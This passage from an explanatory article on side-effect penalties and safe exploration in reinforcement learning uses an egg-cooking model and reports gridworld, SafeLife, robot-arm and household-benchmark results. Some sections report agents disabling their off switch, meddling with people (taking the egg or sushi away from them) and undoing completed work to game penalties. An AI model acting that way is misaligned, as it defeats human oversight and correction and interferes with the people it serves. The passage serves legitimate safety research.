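This *reversibility penalty* doesn't help with the egg, because nobody can uncook one. A cooked egg, a burnt egg and a kitchen fire all have a deviation of 1, so the agent loses β points as soon as it cooks, however the cooking goes. If β is below 6.28, the hasty policy is still the best choice and burns 9.1% of eggs. If β is higher, the agent serves every egg raw. No value of β makes it cook more carefully, and once the egg has started to cook, setting fire to a paper towel adds nothing to the penalty.

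*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in the same 2018 paper, measures how much the agent can no longer reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × the sum over all states x of max{ R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 }

N is the number of states, and R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is the highest probability of ever reaching x. Other versions also reduce R for each step the agent takes to get there.

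From a raw egg, the agent can reach all five doneness levels. From a cooked egg, it can reach only levels 3 and 4 (assuming it can put the egg back in the pan), so cooking loses three of the five levels. A burnt egg stays burnt, so burning loses four. Burning now gets a larger penalty than cooking, but only by 0.2β, and three quarters of the penalty for a burnt egg comes from doing the task at all.

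Adding a paper towel that is either intact or burnt gives ten possible combinations of egg state and towel state.

| Outcome | Reversibility | Share of states lost |
|---|---|---|
| Egg raw, towel intact | 0 | 0 |
| Egg raw, towel burnt | 1 | 0.5 |
| Egg cooked, towel intact | 1 | 0.6 |
| Egg cooked, towel burnt | 1 | 0.8 |
| Egg burnt, towel intact | 1 | 0.8 |
| Egg burnt, towel burnt | 1 | 0.9 |

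Burning the towel adds 0.5 to the deviation while the egg is raw, 0.2 once it is cooked and 0.1 once it is burnt. Side effects therefore add less to the deviation after an irreversible task, because fewer combinations are left to lose.

The count also weights every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. If only level 3 had any weight, a cooked egg would incur no penalty and a burnt egg would incur the full penalty of β. But to set those weights, someone has to decide that cooked eggs are worth keeping and burnt ones aren't, which is the kind of rule the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

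Lindner and colleagues make a similar point about a chemical plant. If the penalty depends on the mass of waste the plant releases, an agent will prefer a small amount of toxic waste to a larger amount of harmless waste, because the penalty measures how much has changed and not whether the change is bad.

### Goals the agent might have later

*Attainable utility preservation*, due to Turner and others, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some extra reward functions, which can be random, and the agent loses points when an action changes how well it could do on them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the agent's reward as

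r(s, a) − (λ/n) × the sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

where n is the number of extra reward functions and λ is the weight. Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could earn from the i-th function after taking action a now, and "nothing" is the action of doing nothing. The hope is that an action which leaves many arbitrary goals attainable also leaves the designer's real, unstated goal attainable. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses, whereas relative reachability as defined above counts only losses.

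Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter, which is that someone may want another task done afterwards in the same place. They add a bonus for still being able to do it:

β × D(s) × the sum over i of F(i) × V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i. V_i(s) is the average of γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i from state s, so it is 1 for a task already done and 0 for an impossible one. D(s) is 1 at the end of the episode and 1 − γ before it. In the experiments, every state is equally likely to be the next goal. With γ close to 1 and only doneness levels as goals, the agent keeps the whole bonus if the egg is raw, two fifths if it is cooked and one fifth if it is burnt. The differences between these fractions are the same as for relative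 reachability.

The bonus can make an agent meddle. If somebody is about to eat the last egg, every future task involving that egg will soon be impossible, so the agent has a reason to take it away from them. Krakovna and colleagues call this an *interference incentive*. They remove it by imagining a second agent that starts from the baseline state and attempts the same future task. The bonus then depends on whichever of the two takes longer:

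V_i(s, s′) = the average of γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s′))

where N_i is the number of steps to the goal. The first agent gets no credit for keeping the egg, because in the baseline somebody has eaten it.

They prove that, if actions have predictable results, no policy earns a larger bonus than following the baseline. This is harder to guarantee when results depend on chance. In their example, a person who walks into a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere on those occasions or break the vase on the others, so it has to compare its effects with what would have happened on that occasion had it followed the baseline. They don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

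### Boxes, coins and sushi

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task bonus in *gridworlds*, small rooms divided into squares, where the agent moves one square at a time. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal with or without taking the dish. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal.

Box comes from AI Safety Gridworlds, a suite of small tests that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. Each test has a performance score that covers both the goal and safety, and the agent never sees it. In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Even the better push can't be fully undone, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. In Soko-coin, the agent collects coins, which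 vanish when taken, and it can reach them faster by pushing boxes against walls.

The table shows the average number of times per episode that the agent interfered (in Sushi) or caused a side effect (elsewhere).

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
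| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, learned, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A reward for reversibility prevented the side effect in Vase, where the task needs no permanent change. Box and Soko-coin require an irreversible action, so the agent would lose that reward whatever it did, and it behaved as if the reward did not exist. The exact future-task agent with a baseline avoided every side effect wherever it could run, but it ran out of memory on the largest test. A learned version, which estimates the future-task reward with a small neural network, ran on every test but still caused about a third of the possible side effects in the largest one.

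Box and Soko-coin show that an agent can make a necessary permanent change and still avoid unnecessary ones. But both are easier than cooking an egg, because a slightly longer route always avoids the harm.

### Doing nothing on a hot stove

The baseline matters as much as the measure. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent incurs a penalty for any change in the room, including changes made by people. In the 2018 experiments, this led agents using relative reachability or attainable utility to take the sushi off the belt.

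An *inaction baseline* avoids this by comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes this as the usual choice. The comparison can assume that the agent does nothing from the start of the episode, so that the stove is never lit, or only from the previous step. Attainable utility preservation uses the second version, called the *stepwise* baseline, which fails once the pan is hot.

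Suppose the egg is at level 3 and the agent lifts it out. The egg would have burnt if the agent had done nothing, so saving it is a deviation from the baseline. Level 3 is reachable after lifting but not after doing nothing. A measure that penalises any change therefore gives the agent a penalty of 0.2β for the rescue, while a measure that penalises only lost options gives none. Neither measure penalises leaving the egg to burn. The 10 points of task reward give the agent a reason to rescue its own egg. If somebody else has left a second egg in the pan, the agent gets no task reward for rescuing it, so a penalty on any change means the rescue lowers its total reward.

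The same thing happens earlier in the cooking. An egg left alone in a hot pan cooks as if on high heat, so high heat counts as doing nothing. Low heat at level 2 counts as a deviation because it usually keeps the egg at that level. It leaves level 2 reachable with probability 0.75 instead of 0, and level 3 with probability 1 instead of 0.9. These differences add up to 0.85, or 0.17 when averaged over five levels. A penalty on any change is therefore 0.17β per step for the careful cook and zero for the hasty one. A penalty on lost options is zero for both, so it neither discourages nor encourages careful cooking.

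*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines the stepwise baseline with a penalty on negative changes only. That suits the hot stove, but an agent penalised only for losses may disable its own off switch. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in 2018, using inaction from the start as the baseline. Agents penalised only for lost options disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change did not. An agent that avoids being switched off gains options, and only a penalty on any change discourages that.

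Starting the inaction baseline earlier doesn't always help, as Lindner and colleagues point out, because the agent may take over a process that is already running. If a robot takes over a hot pan with an egg at level 2 and does nothing, the egg burns. The baseline is therefore a burnt egg, and a penalty for options lost relative to that baseline is zero however the egg turns out.

The designer could compare actions with a safe default, such as "lift the egg", instead of with inaction. At level 2, the penalty for lost levels is then 0.22β for high heat and 0.20β for low heat over the four steps that low heat takes on average. This favours the careful policy, but only slightly. Lindner and colleagues note that designing a safe default takes expert knowledge and isn't always feasible, and they call it an open problem for tasks that need continuous control.

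### Undoing and leaving undone

An agent can also reduce its penalty by undoing what it has done, which researchers call *offsetting*. In another of the 2018 tests, a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for removing it from the belt. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the vase breaks in the baseline, and the agent keeps losing points while the real vase is intact. The agent therefore collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because the agent loses points for each action only once, when it acts.

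But an agent should sometimes undo its own effects. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, the vase is intact in that baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it.

The stepwise baseline misses this kind of delayed harm unless the designer adds *inaction rollouts*, which simulate what would happen if the agent took its action and then did nothing more, and compare that with what would happen if it had done nothing at all. The vase breaks in the rollout, so the agent is penalized when it opens the door. Closing the door afterward doesn't remove that penalty, and by the next step the broken vase is already the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to go back and close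 the door.

Lighting the stove is like opening the door. A rollout from the first step of heating ends with a burnt egg, because the simulated agent never takes the egg off the heat. The agent is therefore penalized by nearly 0.8β immediately, even if it was about to cook the egg perfectly. After that, a fire from a stove left on would count as part of the default outcome, so the agent would have no reason to turn the stove off. Lindner and colleagues object that such a rollout ignores how the agent plans to finish what it starts. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next.

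Krakovna and colleagues prefer inaction from the start, because it allows useful offsetting. To stop the harmful kind, they would have the task reward pay for every state in which the task is complete. An agent that earned points for as long as the vase was intact would not put it back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough for the agent to ignore side effects.
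- Some tasks have no single state that counts as complete.
- An agent that keeps earning points after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

Lindner and colleagues propose separating the consequences of success from the by-products of achieving it. The agent should not interfere with someone eating the cooked egg, which is a consequence of success, but it should undo by-products such as a hot stove. To tell the two apart, the agent needs a model of what causes what, and Lindner and colleagues have worked out this approach only for tasks with a definite goal state.

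### No weight that works

Even with the right baseline and measure, the designer has to choose β. Suppose the agent receives a single penalty at the end of the episode, equal to β times the share of doneness levels it has lost compared with never lighting the stove. The hasty policy then earns 6.28 − 0.618β on average, the careful policy earns 4.46 − 0.6β, and lifting the egg immediately earns 0.

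The careful policy beats the hasty one only if the weight β is above 100, but once β is above about 10, the agent does best by serving the egg raw. As β rises, the agent therefore goes straight from burning 9.1% of eggs to cooking none, without ever being careful. Krakovna and colleagues tried weights of 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and so on, and used the highest at which the exact agent still earned the full task reward. Among those weights, 10 is the highest at which the agent still cooks the egg, and it does so hastily.

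Lindner and colleagues warn that if a cautious designer starts with a high weight and lowers it until the agent begins to do something useful, a single reduction can take the agent from inaction to unsafe behaviour. They also cite a finding by Armstrong and Levinstein that the range of useful weights can be very small. In the egg model, raising the reward for a cooked egg from 10 points to 25 creates a range of useful weights, from 25 to about 32.

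Burning the egg is a known harm, so the designer can address it with a separate penalty or limit and use the impact penalty to protect things like the towel. Suppose a rule against burning the egg already makes the agent cook carefully, and the towel will catch fire unless the agent spends 1 point moving it. Burning the towel raises the lost share from 0.6 to 0.8, so the agent moves it if β is above 5. The agent still cooks only if β is below about 5.8. The impact penalty can therefore protect a towel that no rule covers, but only within a narrow range of β that a designer couldn't calculate for a real kitchen.

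Another approach limits how much task reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, call this allowance *slack*. The agent puts its task first, then reduces side effects as far as the slack permits. In one example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. The owner might prefer a slightly dirty rug if avoiding it took the robot ten times as long.

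Slack works much better than a weight for the egg. The careful policy gives up 1.82 points and loses slightly fewer levels than the hasty one. Any slack from 1.82 up to just under 6.28 leads to careful cooking, because serving the egg raw would give up 6.28 points. This assumes that the agent always takes the same action in the same state. If it could choose at random, it could give up the same 1.82 points by cooking hastily 71% of the time and serving the egg raw otherwise, which loses fewer levels on average than careful cooking.

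Saisubramanian and colleagues also suggest changing the surroundings instead of the agent. In the kitchen, a person could clear away the paper towels before the robot starts. This would also deal with side effects that the robot can't avoid by itself.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight while the agent is in use, raising it after harm and lowering it otherwise. This guarantees that the long-run rate of harm stays at or below a chosen target, provided that the agent becomes safe when the weight is high enough. The guarantee therefore wouldn't hold on a hot stove if the agent's default is to do nothing.

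### SafeLife

Gridworlds like Box have a handful of fixed layouts, usually with one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent has to create patterns in marked areas or remove red ones, and damaging the fragile green patterns nearby doesn't affect its reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. On some boards, "spawners" keep producing new yellow cells at random.

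Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. These are the results for creating patterns, where 100% is the most the agent could complete or disrupt.

| Weight | Static board: task done | Static board: side effects | Board with spawners: task done | Board with spawners: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 35% | 48% | 27% |
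| 0.5 | 48% | 33% | 39% | 22% |
| 1.0 | 42% | 21% | 29% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 26% | 13% | 3% | 7% |

On the static board, a weight of 1 reduced side effects by two fifths, with a modest loss of performance. With spawners, side effects didn't fall much until the agent had almost stopped doing the task. The starting-state baseline also caused interference. When the task was to remove patterns, even a weight of 0.5 raised the disruption of yellow cells from 9% to 91%, because agents destroyed new growth to return the board to its starting state.

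Turner and colleagues did better a year later with attainable utility preservation. They used a single extra reward function, the output of a network trained to compress the agent's observations into one number. On a board with spawners, their agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent trained without a penalty and caused 39% of its side effects. The results on static boards were mixed. Side effects fell to 28% on the easiest task, but only to 63% on a more crowded board, where the agent also earned less. On a removal task, they fell by a quarter. Most of these figures come from levels that the agents had trained on. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving. These old results with small networks are weak evidence of what a current agent could do.

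Schimpf and Fluri argue in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task bonus all need a learning period before they can prevent side effects. If the agent learns in a simulator, its estimates may be wrong in a real kitchen. If it learns in the real kitchen, it can start a fire before it has learned how harmful a fire is. The paper reports no experiments, but the objection follows directly from the formulas, which depend on values the agent has to estimate.

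### Listing what may change

In *whitelisting*, the designer lists permitted changes rather than forbidden ones, and the agent loses points for any change not on the list. If "raw to cooked" is on the list, the agent is penalized for burning the egg but not for cooking it, so any penalty above 20 points produces the careful policy. The penalty also protects the towel and the pan's coating, although nobody listed them.

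The designer still has to list every change the task requires. Cooking an egg also cracks a shell, melts some butter and dirties a plate. If the list omits one of these, the agent is penalized for it and may refuse to cook. That is safer than forgetting to prohibit a harmful change, at least while the stove is off. Permissions can also be too broad. The agent must be allowed to turn the stove on, but leaving it on afterwards isn't a change, so a penalty on unlisted changes can't discourage it.

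Whitelisting also depends on what the agent can recognise. A robot with no category for a contaminated surface will not detect a forbidden change when it spreads raw egg over the worktop.

A more basic problem is that an agent may try to prevent other people from making forbidden changes. If "cooked to eaten" isn't on the list of allowed changes and every change counts, the agent has a reason to keep the egg away from whoever ordered it. The designer can exempt changes that would have happened without the agent, but this brings back the inaction baseline and its problem with hot stoves. The exemption also doesn't cover people's reactions to the agent. Somebody who smells the egg may come in and use up the bread, which they wouldn't have done if the agent had stayed idle.

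The agent could instead ask about changes that the list doesn't settle. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and others in which the agent first looks for a way to do its task without changing any feature of its surroundings that it isn't sure it may change. If there is none, it asks a person which of those features it may change. The designer has to describe the world as separate features, which Krakovna and colleagues count as extra work. In a later version, the agent stops work if it finds that side effects are unavoidable. A cooking robot would have to find that out before lighting the stove.

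## Learning where harm begins without causing it

An agent that no longer burns eggs may have burned many while learning. In the earlier example of Lagrangian training, the agent stayed hasty for five rounds before the multiplier was high enough to change its policy. If it cooked 100 eggs per round, it burned about 45 before it first cooked carefully. The method needs those burned eggs to raise the multiplier.

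A designer has to ask both whether the finished policy is safe and how much harm the agent does while learning it. In *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) criticise methods based on constrained decision processes for not minimising violations during learning.

Harm during learning is hard to avoid with an egg because cooked is only one level below burnt. A safeguard that kept every egg at least two levels below burnt would stop it at level 2, which is still raw, so the agent would never find out that a cooked egg earns 10 points. Without a safeguard, the agent learns about burning by burning eggs. High heat at level 2 burns one egg in ten, so the agent has a 35% chance of seeing no burn in ten tries. It needs 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and burns about three eggs on average in those tries.

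Burning three eggs does little harm, but neural networks usually need far more than three examples. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a standard agent to collect apples in a simulated arena with no walls. Even in the best case, it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. The penalty for each fall was 1 point, and training didn't converge with penalties of 5 or 10.

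### Three hundred clean eggs

Showing that a policy is safe also takes many eggs. If a policy burns a share p of its eggs, the chance that it cooks n eggs in a row without burning any is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the burn rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, that gives

p ≈ 3 / n

| Eggs cooked, none burnt | 95% upper bound on the burn rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
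| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A designer who wants to show a burn rate below 1% therefore needs 299 trials without a burn. If one egg burns, the total number of trials needed rises to 473. Even a policy that burns only 0.5% of its eggs has only a 22% chance of cooking 299 without burning any.

The trials must be independent and come from one fixed policy. An agent that is still learning changes its policy at every update, so the eggs it cooked last week are weak evidence about how it cooks today.

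Robot experiments are usually much smaller than this. *SafeDojo* (2026) tests real robot arms on five tasks, one of which is putting a slice of bread into a toaster with a box in the way. A run counts as a safe success only if the arm finishes the task without touching the box. Each method gets ten runs per task, so a method with a perfect score could still have a true collision rate of 26%.

### Burning simulated eggs

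In a simulator, the agent can burn any number of eggs without causing real harm, but an inaccurate simulation can teach it the wrong policy. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 100 points for burning, five times what is needed to make the agent careful, but the chance of a double step is 2% in the simulator and 10% in reality. High heat at level 2 is worth −1 + (0.98 × 10) − (0.02 × 100) = 6.8 points in simulation, more than the 6 points for low heat. The agent therefore learns the hasty policy and burns 9.1% of real eggs.

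Any simulated chance above 2.7% would have produced the careful policy. Overestimating the chance does no harm in the egg model, so an unsure designer should guess high.

Simulation has worked for some fragile food. In *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot learned to handle tofu and foam with a penalty for the stress it put on them. Policies that damaged the tofu often closed the gripper tightly around it while pushing it to the goal. The robot needed the penalty to learn gentle handling, and 20 demonstrations and a gradual increase in difficulty helped further. The researchers also tested the robot on real foam. A simulator for this task has to model forces accurately, whereas one for cooking an egg would have to model heating and browning accurately.

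### Copying a careful cook

The agent could instead copy a person who already cooks eggs well. This burns no eggs during training if the copy is exact, but small errors near the boundary can burn too many. For example, if the agent copies the careful policy but mistakenly uses high heat in one of every 20 steps at level 2, it burns about 1.6% of its eggs, which is over a 1% limit.

The demonstrations also contain no burnt eggs, so the agent can't tell whether the cook turns the heat down out of necessity or habit. If the designer then lets the agent improve by trial and error, it will try high heat at level 2 to save time, and nine times out of ten this will work.

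Rahtz and colleagues add that the quality of the demonstrations limits how well an imitator can perform. Imitation can also fail to teach the task at all, as with the hot-dog robots, which never managed to cook despite having 200 demonstrations.

### Labelling burns that never happened

People can recognise a burnt egg in a picture, so the agent could learn from their judgements of imagined eggs before it cooks real ones. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues developed a method for this, called ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). It first learns from recorded behaviour to predict what each action does. It then uses these predictions to make up short sequences of events, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns to predict these labels. The agent starts acting only when the person is satisfied with the reward model.

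ReQueST makes up four kinds of behaviour, which DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) illustrates with a car-racing game:

- Behaviour the reward model is unsure about, such as driving to the edge of the road and slowing down.
- Behaviour it rates highly, such as following the road round a bend. A person can catch mistakes here before the agent exploits them.
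- Behaviour it rates badly, such as leaving the road as fast as possible.
- Behaviour unlike anything labelled so far, such as staying still.

Each sequence is chosen to maximise

usefulness + w × log(probability)

where the probability is how likely the sequence is according to the learned predictions. A low weight w allows strange sequences that may be informative, while a high one keeps them realistic. Strict realism worked best in the racing game, where people would find impossible images hard to judge.

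In a simple navigation task, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the trained agent never entered one. Agents that could ask only about places they had visited ended up in the trap 75% of the time. However, the researchers had deliberately put the trap where those agents would rarely go during training, and used a program in place of the person. The recordings also came from random actions, which could themselves do harm. Reddy and colleagues reply that the same recordings can be used for many later tasks, and that safe demonstrations could replace them.

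Rahtz and colleagues tried this with real people in the apple arena. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring it while trying not to fall. Rating imagined clips took another 10 hours. For each clip, the contractors drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and went negative near the edge.

This led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard training, and every fall during training was a contractor's mistake. Removing the recordings that contained falls made no significant difference to the finished agent's safety. The agent did worse at the task, eating two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three.

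Simple labels worked much worse than curves. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had few examples of the goal to learn from. An agent learning to cook an egg could have the same problem, since random actions at a stove rarely include lifting out a cooked egg at the right moment.

Rahtz and colleagues point out that the method relies partly on states that are nearly unsafe. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor passes from safe to unsafe almost instantly, so a person has few earlier states to give a low rating. A real egg is easier in this respect because it browns before it burns.

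The harder problem is predicting the burn. If every recording ends with a properly cooked egg, the learned predictions may show an egg staying cooked however long it is in the pan, leaving no burnt eggs for people to label. For the cup, Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording what happens to plastic cups. A designer could similarly burn a few eggs on purpose, but couldn't deliberately set fire to the kitchen.

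### A second policy that takes over

Another option is to train a separate *safety policy* only to get out of danger, and let it take control when the learner gets too close to harm. The results depend heavily on what it does then. Suppose it lifts the egg whenever the learner is about to use high heat at level 2. No egg burns, but while the learner stays hasty, 91% of eggs come out raw. The learner does have an incentive to switch to low heat, which is worth 6 points, because high heat at level 2 now earns nothing.

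If the safety policy switches to low heat instead, every egg comes out cooked. But the learner then earns the same reward whichever setting it proposes, so it may never learn to turn the heat down itself. It would go back to burning 9.1% of eggs if the designer removed the safety policy.

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) tested such a takeover in two simulated tasks. In one, a cart had to move to chosen positions while balancing a pole. In the other, a drone had to fly to chosen points without tilting too far or leaving its airspace. As with the hot stove, doing nothing in either task leads to failure.

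The researchers first trained the safety policy in simulation, starting it from many different situations. It also learned to estimate how many steps it would need to return to a stable state and how close it would come to failing on the way. To be cautious, the researchers averaged only the worst tenth of the predicted outcomes.

They then trained a second policy to reach goals. At every step, both policies proposed an action. In the cart task, the safety policy took over if recovery was predicted to take more than 70 steps, or if the cart would come too close to failing. The goal-seeking policy regained control once its proposed action was predicted to leave the cart fewer than 30 steps from recovery.

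| Task | Training runs | Steps per run | Most mistakes in any run | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 12 | 500,000 | 27 | About 70% |
| Drone | 9 | 1 million | 7 | Almost as many as without the safety policy |

Some runs with the safety policy had no mistakes. An agent trained without it made far more mistakes but reached about 98% of the goals in the cart task. The safety policy led to fewer goals reached, largely because it kept the cart away from goals near the ends of the track, where going past the end counted as a mistake. A cautious safeguard would similarly keep an egg from reaching level 3.

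All the mistakes in the cart task happened while the safety policy was in control, so the system had detected the danger but switched too late. The number of mistakes also depended heavily on how the safety policy's training had gone. One version allowed no mistakes in three runs, while the worst allowed more than 25. Before a typical failure, the networks' estimates of the danger differed sharply, which suggests that the safety policy's training had included few similar situations. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose using such differences as a signal to switch earlier.

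### Staged failures on a real arm

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, used a similar takeover on a real robot arm. A person spent 30 to 60 minutes per task steering the arm through examples of doing the task, recovering from near-failures and failing. A network learned from these examples to predict failures a few steps ahead. When the predicted risk of an action was too high, a recovery policy chose a different action. The learner then trained on the action the arm carried out, so a cook trained this way could learn to turn down the heat.

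Over 50 training episodes on each of three tasks, the arm had 73.1% fewer failures on average with the safeguard than with the same training without it. In one task, the arm had to push an object, which the researchers only assumed was fragile, to a spot behind a wall without hitting the wall. Its final score on that task was about the same with the safeguard (364) as without it (369).

The protected agent failed less often, but in a simulated version of the fragile-object task it still failed in about 3,400 episodes during a million steps of training. The method also needs examples of failure, which are easy to stage when the failure is a ruined egg but not when it is a fire.

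### When the safeguard is too careful

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues also tried stricter settings in the cart task. When the safety policy took over at 30 steps instead of 70, no run had a mistake, but the cart reached very few goals. A safeguard like this can also prevent its own improvement, because the agent never collects the data that would show which forbidden actions are harmless.

One response is to change the rules in stages. Omi and colleagues use an automaton, like the one for the hot-dog robots, to penalise the agent when it breaks the current rule. In their Minecraft-like example, lava is forbidden at first. A later rule permits lava once the agent has collected wood and visited a workbench, because the agent could then build a bridge. The agent applies the caution it learned in one task to the next, and the researchers report close to the minimum possible number of violations.

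For the egg, the first rule could forbid high heat entirely, the second could allow it only at level 0, and the third could allow it at levels 0 and 1. The automaton doesn't block violations, so the agent may have to break each rule to learn it. But if a rule forbade high heat at level 2, nine in ten violations would leave the egg unburnt.

Staged rules depend on the designer knowing when to relax them. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let the data decide. Their agent starts with a cautious policy that is safe but performs poorly. Before each action, it checks whether

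harm so far + pessimistic estimate of harm to come < limit

The estimate assumes the agent takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. It is higher where the agent's predictions are uncertain. If the total is under the limit, the learner acts. Otherwise, the cautious policy does. As the agent gathers data, the uncertainty shrinks and the cautious policy takes over less often.

The researchers prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the limit throughout training, provided the cautious policy is safe and the world behaves smoothly enough. They also tested the method on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive round three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car eventually earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy and always stayed within the limit. The limit has to be above zero. Harm is never negative, so with a limit of zero the condition could never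 hold and the agent would follow the cautious policy forever.

In the egg model, the cautious policy could be low heat throughout, which never burns the egg but averages −2 points. Suppose the designer knows that one step of high heat adds at most three levels, and permits a new use of high heat once the upper bound on the chance of burning is below 1%. From level 0, even a three-level jump only cooks the egg, so the agent can try high heat there immediately and finish with low heat, which raises its average to 1.4 points.

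After 299 eggs without a three-level jump, the upper bound on the chance of one is 1%. Only a three-level jump could burn an egg from level 1, so after one more egg without one, the safeguard permits high heat at level 1 too, and the average rises to 4.46. By then the agent will have seen about 30 two-level jumps, any of which would have burnt an egg at level 2. The safeguard therefore still forbids high heat at level 2, and the agent has reached the careful policy without burning an egg.

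If the designer had also forbidden high heat at level 0 because nobody had tried it, the agent would have learned nothing about high heat and stayed at −2 points. But the method works only if high heat has the same effect at every level. A real egg might cook faster once it has started to dry out, in which case 300 eggs heated from raw would be poor evidence about what happens later in cooking.

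## Testing whether an agent finishes the task safely

If an agent burns none of 299 eggs in a test, the designer can be 95% confident that it burns fewer than 1% of them. But an agent that never lights the stove would also burn none, so the designer has to count the cooked eggs too. How the test combines the two counts can change which agent scores best.

### Three agents and a hundred eggs

Suppose three agents get 100 eggs each. The first always cooks on high heat. The second cooks the same way but lights the stove for only 55 of its eggs. The third does nothing.

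| Agent | Cooked | Burnt | Left raw | Burnt, as a share of eggs heated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooks | 91 | 9 | 0 | 9.0% |
| Cooks about half the time | 50 | 5 | 45 | 9.1% |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |

The first agent ranks highest by cooked eggs, but ranking by burnt eggs reverses the order. The second agent follows the policy that met the earlier 5% limit on burning, and the last column shows that its cooking is no safer.

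A designer could combine the counts by giving one point for each cooked egg and subtracting k points for each burnt one. The first, second and idle agents then score 91 − 9k, 50 − 5k and 0. The first agent scores highest if k is below about 10.1, and the idle agent does if k is higher. The second agent never scores highest, because it beats the first only when k is above 10.25, where its score is negative. The careful policy would cook all 100 eggs and burn none, so no agent could beat it on any of these measures.

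*Safe success* is the share of runs in which the agent meets the task goal and breaks no safety condition. In the egg model, this is the share of eggs cooked, since a burnt egg doesn't count as cooked. Safe success is lower than task success when an agent reaches its goal but breaks a safety condition in the same run. If the first agent also left the stove on after 30 of its 91 cooked eggs, its task success would still be 91%, but it would break a safety condition in 39% of runs and its safe success would be 61%.

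The safe success rate can't be calculated from the task success rate and the violation rate alone. If an agent cooks the egg in 91% of runs and violates a constraint in 39%, its safe success rate could be as low as 52%, because every violation might have happened in a run that cooked the egg. Test results should therefore report all three rates.

Tests should also include an agent that does nothing, for comparison. This agent breaks no rules on a task that begins in a safe state, so a low violation count on such a task doesn't show skill. If the task begins with an egg in a hot pan, the idle agent burns it, and even a simple count of violations will distinguish a cautious agent from an idle one.

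### Four household tests

Several recent benchmarks test whether agents finish household chores safely. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 161 scenarios with 388 safety risks in a simulated home. At each step, the agent sees pictures from five cameras and chooses one of 18 skills, such as opening a cabinet or switching on a burner. A program checks about a quarter of the safety conditions just before a risky step, such as whether a stained plate is clean before the agent puts an apple on it. It checks the rest after the risky step, such as whether the agent turned the stove off.

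The researchers tried three prompts: a general reminder to consider hazards, an instruction to list the risks before planning, and a statement of the test's actual safety conditions. Each cell in the table shows task success, then safe success.

| Model | General reminder | List the risks first | Told the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% / 33.8% | 53.8% / 33.8% | 76.3% / 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% / 42.5% | 75.0% / 52.5% | 66.3% / 58.8% |
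| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% / 38.8% | 56.3% / 33.8% | 83.8% / 66.3% |
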